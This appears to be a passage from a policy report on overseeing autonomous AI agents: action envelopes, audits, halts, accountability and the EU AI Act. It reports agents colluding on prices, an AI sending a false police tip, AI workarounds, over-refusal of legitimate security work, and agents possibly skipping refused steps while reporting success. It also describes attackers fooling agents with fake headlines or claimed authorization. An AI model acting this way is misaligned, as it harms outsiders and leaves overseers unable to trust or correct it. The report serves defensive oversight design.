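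Agents can also harm outsiders without any shock or false information. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which competing AI agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found near-monopoly prices in some configurations and competitive prices in others. A limit on how often each agent may change its price would not reveal the problem, because detecting it requires comparing the agents' prices with those of a competitive market.

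These are all simulations, and there is little evidence from real deployments. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, found no study that records coordination between different firms' AI agents in a live market. It also cites experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited.

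On October 19, 2025, a failure in ordinary automation made Amazon's database service DynamoDB unreachable in its Northern Virginia region, and the effects on customers lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program drew up plans for directing traffic to servers, and three independent copies of another program applied them. One copy fell far behind while applying an old plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the service's main address, a second copy had applied a newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one, the second copy deleted the old one, and the service had no addresses left. Engineers had to repair this manually because the automation couldn't.

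Each copy followed a sensible rule. The same thing could happen to two AI agents if one checks the state of a system, spends several minutes deciding, and then acts on what it saw. The fix is for each agent to check again as it acts, with software that lets only one agent change the system at a time. In a different part of the outage, faulty health checks had removed working equipment from service. AWS also announced a cap on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove. Such a cap is useful because nobody has to predict which programs will interact badly.

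### When an attacker supplies the trigger

Someone who learns what triggers a defense can set it off deliberately to do harm. In Wang and Saxena's market, an attacker could sell borrowed shares, post a fake headline, wait for the agents to sell and then buy the shares back at a lower price. The attacker wouldn't need to break into any agent. People were vulnerable to the same trick long before AI agents existed. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

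The grid has this problem too. *On the Use of Safety Critical Control for Cyber-Physical Security* (2023) considers an attacker who falsifies the measurements a control center uses to manage generation, to push frequency far enough from normal that relays disconnect generators. That attacker has to get into the utility's network, whereas an attacker can often reach an AI agent through a web page, an email or a news story. Attackers can also persuade an agent. Oktenli describes a 2025 intrusion into roughly 30 organizations in which attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise.

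An attacker can exploit even the limits. Suppose the address-blocking agent from the previous section can block at most 200 addresses a day. An attacker could first provoke 200 useless blocks, then begin the real attack once the agent can block no more. The company could hold half the blocks in reserve until a person has reviewed the first 100, but that would make the agent less effective against a large attack that came without a decoy.

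The usual fix is to require a second, independent source before acting. In the simulated market, this eliminated the agents' reaction to the fake headline. But when the check failed for half of the 400 agents, for instance because a second outlet had copied the story, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Checking who published a story isn't enough either. The four historical hoaxes that Wang and Saxena also tested would probably have passed such a check, because they spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. Waiting for confirmation also uses up part of the decision window, and some defenses must act too quickly to wait.

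### When the model changes

NERC exempts like-for-like relay replacements from review because a relay of the same type with the same settings should behave like the one it replaces. An AI model has no comparable replacement. The written limits are identical in every row of the table above, yet if all 400 owners switched from GPT-5.6 Luna to DeepSeek V4 Flash, the deepest fall in an outside crash would go from 9.2% to 17.3%.

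A small change to agents' standing instructions can also change how they trade. Wang and Saxena added one sentence describing the investor as, for example, a cautious retiree or a day trader. Without that sentence, Luna agents had ignored price changes. With a mix of five such descriptions, 400 Luna agents deepened the outside crash from 9.2% to 12.7%, because those playing trend-following traders sold as prices fell.

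Ghanem lets only people replace a model, and would also file each envelope with the measurements that justified it. The law offers less help. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes a system's limits are clear when it enters service and its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that neither assumption suits agents well. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will also not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

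The evidence supports treating these changes as modifications:

| Change | Why it matters | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | It may react differently to the same situation | Repeat the tests and approve again |
| New standing instructions | One sentence can change when the agent acts | Repeat the tests, and approve again if behavior changes |
| New tool, or new powers for an existing tool | It creates new sequences of steps | Review the combinations and approve again |
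| Many more agents with the same envelope | Harm can appear only above a certain number | Repeat the tests with the new number |
| Wider limits | The worst case grows | Recalculate the worst case and approve again |
| Tighter limits | The agent may fail to act when needed | Check that it can still do its job |

Software can do part of this review when the written limits change. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, includes a check that a revision still allows every sequence of calls the old version did. In a test on 51 revisions, the check accepted all 21 that preserved existing behavior and none of the 30 that didn't. A revision that passes can still be dangerous. For example, raising the number of times an agent may send a report from one to two preserves existing behavior but also lets the agent send the report twice. A reviewer needs a separate check for what the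 revision newly permits.

Testing a new model is harder, because rare failures take many runs to find. Pandey and colleagues found no leaks in 80 runs of the scheduling test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which shows only that the leak rate is probably below 3.7%. To show with 95% confidence that a new model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, an owner would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Few organizations will do this for every update, and a vendor may retire the old model before they finish. Organizations could instead borrow Jim Bridger's approach and run the new model within tighter limits at first. The address-blocking agent might get 20 blocks a day instead of 200 until it has a track record.

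### The case for letting the agent judge

An agent can sometimes recognize a false trigger that a relay would act on, which is an advantage over the narrow, fixed rules favored so far. In 2003, a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, which had no fault, because heavy load looked like one. In 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and markets lost $136 billion in value within minutes. Wang and Saxena blame automated systems that acted on one unverified headline.

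They gave their three models the same tweet, with the president's name removed, and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of them its stated reason was that the news needed confirmation. The tweet had no effect on a simulated market of Luna agents.

A fixed rule also produced the worst result in the experiment. Wang and Saxena tried a stop-loss, a common rule that sells a holding once it has lost a set amount, here 3%. The first sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger more, and in 400 of 450 shocks the price fell by over half. A rule that stopped the agents from trading at the same 3% loss kept them from making the outside crash worse. The difference came from the action each rule took, which people had to get right beforehand.

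Still, Luna's judgment was not dependable, since it sold everything on the Emulex press release every time. Gemini's apparent skill was partly memory. When the tweet used the original name, "Barack Obama", Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and in most of the others it recognized the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, it sold in 96%. Remembering old hoaxes won't help a model when an attacker writes a new one.

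Agents that are allowed to decline an action will sometimes decline when they shouldn't. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that AI models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests to help harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software. Telling a model that it has authorization may make refusals more common, perhaps because attackers also claim to be authorized. The study covered models answering people, who can rephrase a refused request. An agent working alone might skip the refused step and report the job as finished.

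An agent can also be too slow for its judgment to be useful. One widely used trading agent took over four minutes to reach a decision, and no current language model could replace a relay that must act within a tenth of a second. Speed alone doesn't help either. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the outside crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%.

A combination seems better than either extreme. People set the outer limits, and the agent may restrict itself further but never exceed them. A more flexible version lets the limits widen under stated conditions. *SecODD* (2026) proposes this for cyber defense, with an envelope that specifies which responses an agent may use, on which equipment, at what times and at what level of data sensitivity. Isolating a production machine might normally be forbidden but allowed during a severe ransomware alert, provided the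 system has recently verified its own integrity. Owners should be careful with this version, since an attacker who can fake the conditions can unlock the stronger response.

### What evidence would decide between them

The choice depends on how many false alarms the agent recognizes, how many real ones it wrongly dismisses, and what each error costs. As before, let F be the harm from a false operation and M the harm from a missed one. Suppose a trigger fires 1,000 times, and 200 of these are false alarms. A fixed rule acts every time, so its errors cost 200F. Suppose an agent recognizes 80% of the false alarms but also dismisses 10% of the 800 real ones. It acts falsely 40 times and misses 80 real events, at a cost of 40F + 80M. The agent is better when:

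40F + 80M < 200F, or M < 2F

With these numbers, an agent should be able to veto the action if a missed operation does less than twice as much harm as a false one. Locking a customer's account over a small suspicious payment might qualify. Under-frequency load shedding wouldn't, because failing to disconnect some customers can black out everyone.

Nobody seems to have published both error rates for the same agent on real triggers. Wang and Saxena's results show that Luna held its shares during two hoaxes, but not what it would have done if the reports had been true. An agent that distrusts all alarming news would also have held its shares during the hoaxes, but it would miss every real alarm.

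A fair test would give a fixed rule and an agent the same series of real and false alarms, with enough false alarms written for the test that the agent couldn't rely on memory. It would count a correct decision that came too late as a miss. Some rounds would let an attacker study both defenses and try to fool them. Others would run hundreds of copies at once, because an agent that does well alone can still act in the same way as many others at the same time. If the agent still did better than the rule in all these rounds and after a change of model, owners would have good reason to prefer its judgment wherever it had time to decide.

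## Checking afterwards, stopping the system, and who is responsible

When nobody reviews an agent's actions beforehand, people can still oversee it by deciding what to authorize, checking afterwards what it did, and stopping it when necessary. Earlier sections covered authorization. Checking and stopping are often weaker than they look, because an organization can keep logs without reading them and install a stop button without ever testing it.

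### What the records need to contain

Yazdinejad and colleagues want records good enough for an outsider to reconstruct each action. For the security software that disconnects a leaking server, one record would have to link four things:

- **Event:** at 03:00:04, a server started sending data to an unfamiliar address.
- **Input:** the traffic readings that the software received.
- **Assessment:** probable theft, with 94% confidence.
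- **Action:** the software disconnected the server until 04:00.

The record also has to identify which versions of the model and the written limits were in force at the time. Otherwise an auditor might test the vendor's newest model, find nothing wrong, and never learn that an older version made the mistake.

Yazdinejad and colleagues also call for protecting the logs cryptographically. A common method is to store a short fingerprint of each entry in the next one. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the organization has to keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else.

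This protects an entry from later changes but doesn't make it true. If the agent writes its own log, an auditor should compare it with the records of the system it acted on, such as the firewall's list of blocked addresses. A model's explanation of its own actions is even weaker evidence, since the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

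A log of actions also leaves out failures to act, such as when the software detects a theft and does nothing. The log therefore needs to include alerts the software didn't act on and requests that an outside check blocked.

### How many actions to check

Auditors can rarely examine everything an agent did, so they take a random sample. If a share *p* of all actions is wrong, the probability that a sample of *n* actions contains at least one wrong one is:

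1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of actions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong action. That chance is about the same whether the system took 100,000 actions or a million. So an auditor who finds no errors in the sample has good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, assuming the auditor recognizes errors.

This method fails for rare errors, which can be the most harmful ones. The table assumes an agent that takes 100,000 actions a month.

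| Wrong actions that month | Chance that a sample of 300 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 100 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

If the agent erased the wrong customer's records once that month, an auditor would have to read almost the entire log to be reasonably sure of finding the error.

Sorting the actions by how much harm they could do works better than sampling purely at random. Suppose 400 of the 100,000 actions deleted data or sent it outside the company, and these included eight of the month's ten severe errors. An auditor who examined all 400, plus a random 300 of the others, would see at least those eight. A purely random sample of 700 would contain an average of 0.07 severe errors.

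Some actions still need to be chosen for review at random, because sorting them by risk depends on someone knowing which ones are dangerous. Few people would have listed "submitting a web form" as dangerous before Claude used one to send a false police tip, which Anthropic reported 81 days later.

Audits of agents also have to be fast. NERC allows 120 days to analyze an operation, which may suit a grid scheme that seldom acts, but an agent that takes 3,000 actions a day would take another 360,000 in that time. Even a fast audit can only prevent later errors, so it can't replace limits on irreversible actions.

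### Testing the reviewers

The sampling figures are correct only if reviewers recognize every wrong action in the sample. If they catch only 60%, the chance of finding an error in the sample of 300 falls from 95% to 84%, and they need a sample of about 500 to get back to 95%.

Ghanem recommends measuring the catch rate by planting known faults. Suppose an organization adds 50 records of wrong actions to a reviewer's queue over several months, and the reviewer flags 30 of them. The measured catch rate is 60%, although with only 50 tests the true rate could plausibly be between 45% and 74%. If the same reviewer found six real errors in a sample of 1,000 actions, the sample probably contained about ten.

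Planted faults also help keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare, because they give reviewers something to find. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planted records are harmless in an audit because they describe actions that never happened, but when commands are planted in a queue of actions awaiting approval, the organization must make sure they can't run if a reviewer approves them.

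The measured rate applies only to the kinds of faults that someone planted. If these are more obvious than real errors, reviewers will seem better at catching errors than they are. Ghanem also advises organizations to keep the test cases secret and change them regularly, because an attacker who knew them could look for whatever they leave out.

A check that takes less work is to compare how often a reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If 1% of its decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches half of these, the reviewer has less than a 1% chance of approving 1,000 decisions in a row. A reviewer who has done so is very likely catching fewer than half the errors, whatever the official procedure requires.

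Reviewers should also see the evidence before the machine's conclusion. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own judgment first. Ghanem also predicts that reviewers who see the machine's verdict first will tend to miss the same faults as the machine, but this still needs a direct test.

### What a halt has to do

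An attacker who has corrupted a model may also have corrupted every check that runs on the same model, so Ghanem wants the power to halt the agent to be held outside the model. This rules out using a second copy of the model to monitor the first. A person could hold the power, or a simple independent program could count actions and stop the agent at a set number, as long as someone is responsible for the decision to trust that program and for its thresholds.

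Shutting down the model may not stop what it has started. The agent may have commands waiting in a queue, other agents working for it, or jobs scheduled to run later. A complete halt also cancels these and revokes the agent's credentials, so the firewall or database rejects any request that still arrives.

All of this has to happen before the harm becomes intolerable:

time to notice + decide + reach the control + stop every action < time until the harm is intolerable

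The cleanup agent described at the start of this report deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds. If its owner could have tolerated losing ten, the agent had to be stopped within about four and a half seconds, and only an automatic counter could have done that. If an agent sends out 40 wrong invoices an hour, a person has 15 minutes to stop it before the tenth one leaves.

Organizations can find out how long a halt takes by practicing it. Ghanem proposes that they log each drill and how long it took. Suppose five drills take 3, 3, 4, 5 and 14 minutes, and the last took so long because the only person with the password was on a plane. The organization should use 14 minutes, not the average of about six, in its worst-case calculation until it has fixed the problem and repeated the drill. Some drills should take place at night, and each should end with a check for anything that is still running.

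The people who take over also need practice at the work itself. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in the 1980s that as automation becomes more reliable, operators take over less often, in harder cases, and with less practice. Ghanem proposes regular sessions in which operators do the task without the machine.

### Microsoft's draft code

Stopping a model from outside is easier if the model doesn't resist. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026) for its own models. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. They must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

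The rule about failing tasks is meant to prevent workarounds like those Anthropic found in Claude. An agent that stops and reports that it needs an access token lets a person decide whether to provide one. But agents that follow the rule will leave more work unfinished, and users may respond by giving them broader permissions than they need.

The code is not yet in force. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the 37-page document to guide model development from 2027 and has asked the public to comment on it. Even a final version would only describe how Microsoft wants its models to behave. Training may make a model likely to accept shutdown, but the halt also has to work on a model that does not accept it.

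### When stopping is dangerous

Burak Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute proposes that a military system pause before any high-stakes action and abort if it doesn't receive authorization within a set time. This makes sense for a strike near civilian infrastructure, since a system that wrongly holds back destroys nothing. The same rule would be bad for under-frequency load shedding, where failing to act when needed does far more harm than acting unnecessarily.

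Stopping partway through an action can also be worse than either finishing it or never starting. The table gives four examples.

| System | What a sudden stop could cause | Safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moving customer records to a new database | Some records are in each database and neither is complete | Finish or undo the current batch first |
| Security software blocking an attack | The attacker continues, and wrongly blocked customers may stay blocked | Hand over to a fixed rule that slows all logins, and let existing blocks expire |
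| Remedial action scheme at a power plant | The plant keeps sending more power than the lines can safely carry without the scheme | Lower the plant's output, then disarm the scheme |
| Load-shedding relays while frequency is falling | The shortage continues and generators shut down | Wait until frequency has recovered |

An organization therefore has to design a halt for each system, and some systems may need more than one. For the agent moving records, an ordinary halt could let the current batch finish, while an emergency halt would cut the agent off at once, even if that damaged the database. Staff need to know beforehand when to use the emergency halt, because they won't have time to debate it.

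An attacker may also want the system to stop, and can trigger a halt by provoking useless blocks, the same tactic that can use up a daily budget. Handing over to a fixed rule when the system halts limits this problem, because the attacker still faces some defense.

### Who answers for an action nobody approved

Suppose the security software disconnects a healthy server and a customer loses a day's sales. The analyst on duty learns of it an hour later. The manager who set the limits has left the company, and the vendor updated the model last week. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". As Ghanem summarizes it, a learning system's behavior comes increasingly from its training rather than from its designer's choices, so it becomes harder to hold any person fairly responsible.

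Yazdinejad and colleagues, whose paper the Balsillie School of International Affairs published, respond by moving accountability from the moment of action to the time of design. They propose four principles:

- Policy rules must confine the system to a declared envelope.
- The system must turn to a person when it crosses set thresholds.
- Third parties must be able to audit its decisions.
- Operators must coordinate across borders when automatic responses could affect their neighbors.

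Each principle comes with ways to tell whether an operator meets it. An envelope that is incomplete or impossible to audit counts as a failure of governance, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Operators would also track how often the system escalates needlessly, how often it fails to escalate, and how quickly they notify neighbors.

The advantage of moving accountability to design time is that designers have weeks to think about a decision the software will carry out in milliseconds. But who is responsible remains unclear. Yazdinejad and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility ends up spread among designers, vendors, operators and owners.

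Ghanem proposes naming one accountable owner, who must be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. Ghanem also argues that people choose more carefully when they expect to have to justify their choices, which is a reason to name the owner before anything goes wrong.

Oktenli doubts that supervision gives a machine's actions any authority if the supervisor is too slow. When a system acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene, Oktenli considers the action "taken without authority", because the commander is left with the consequences of a decision they never made.

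This claim is too strong if it applies to every fast action. Grid planners decide in advance that relays may disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls to a set level. That decision authorizes the disconnection, even though nobody can intervene in the tenth of a second before the relays trip. Oktenli's own solution also relies on conditions set in advance and enforced by a mechanism outside the model.

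The objection does apply to a system with no real limits and a person who is supposed to veto bad actions. If each action takes two seconds and the person needs 30 seconds to understand it, having a veto doesn't mean the person authorized the action. The objection also applies to vague envelopes. An owner who permits "any response needed to contain an attack" has left almost the whole decision to the agent.

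### The worry about scapegoats

Naming a responsible person also risks blaming them for something they couldn't have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly protect a company and its technology by taking the blame for an accident.

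In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only person convicted. Federal investigators faulted the driver but also criticized Uber for doing too little to prevent its drivers from becoming complacent. The driver could have stopped the car in time, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a system that usually worked.

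Ghanem's framework offers some protection against this. An operator without the skill, information and time to make a decision does not count as oversight, so the organization can't claim that the operator was in control. A fair way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm, and to keep the records that would show it:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Useful record |
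|---|---|---|
| The agent stayed within limits that were too wide | The owner who approved them | The envelope and its worst-case calculation |
| The agent exceeded its limits | Whoever built and maintained the outside check | Requests and the check's responses |
| The supervisor had time to halt the agent and didn't | The supervisor | Time of the first alarm, compared with drill times |
| Nobody could have halted it in time | The owner who allowed it to run anyway | Drill times |
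| The vendor changed the model without notice | The vendor, and the owner if the contract allowed this | Model version for each action |

In the fourth row, the drill times would show that no one could have done better than the supervisor, who could easily be blamed because they were watching and may have pressed the button too late. More than one person may be responsible for the same harm, since a supervisor's mistake doesn't excuse an owner who set careless limits.

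### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight in Article 14, which applies to "high-risk" systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
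- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, so an action envelope could comply. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so an envelope could not normally authorize that action in advance. The law can waive this requirement for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

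The requirement for a safe state is sensible, given how much harm an abrupt stop can do. But Article 14 sets no time within which the halt must work and doesn't require drills, so a provider might comply with a button too slow to help. The requirement to remain aware of over-reliance is also weak, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do little to prevent it. Planted faults would show whether reviewers are checking.

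None of these rules applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

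The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A separate draft covers logging and human oversight (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*).

Many AI agents will fall outside Article 14 even after these dates. The Act doesn't define "agent" and treats each one according to what it does. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but list nothing that would make an ordinary coding agent high-risk, even one that deploys software. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. The owner of such an agent would need the kind of records Yazdinejad and colleagues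 describe, including the model version behind each action.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats oversight as a subject for research and sets no rules. It describes problems on which researchers from universities and AI companies broadly agree, with contributions from governments and civil society. It builds on the 2025 edition, which made monitoring AI systems and intervening after deployment one of its three main areas of research. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), the new edition also has a companion report on managing the risks of autonomous agents.

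European law will therefore require effective oversight while researchers are still working out how to provide it for agents. Providers can prepare in the meantime, and Nannini and colleagues advise them to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Anyone who sets an action envelope needs the same inventory, because they can't limit an action they don't know the agent can take.
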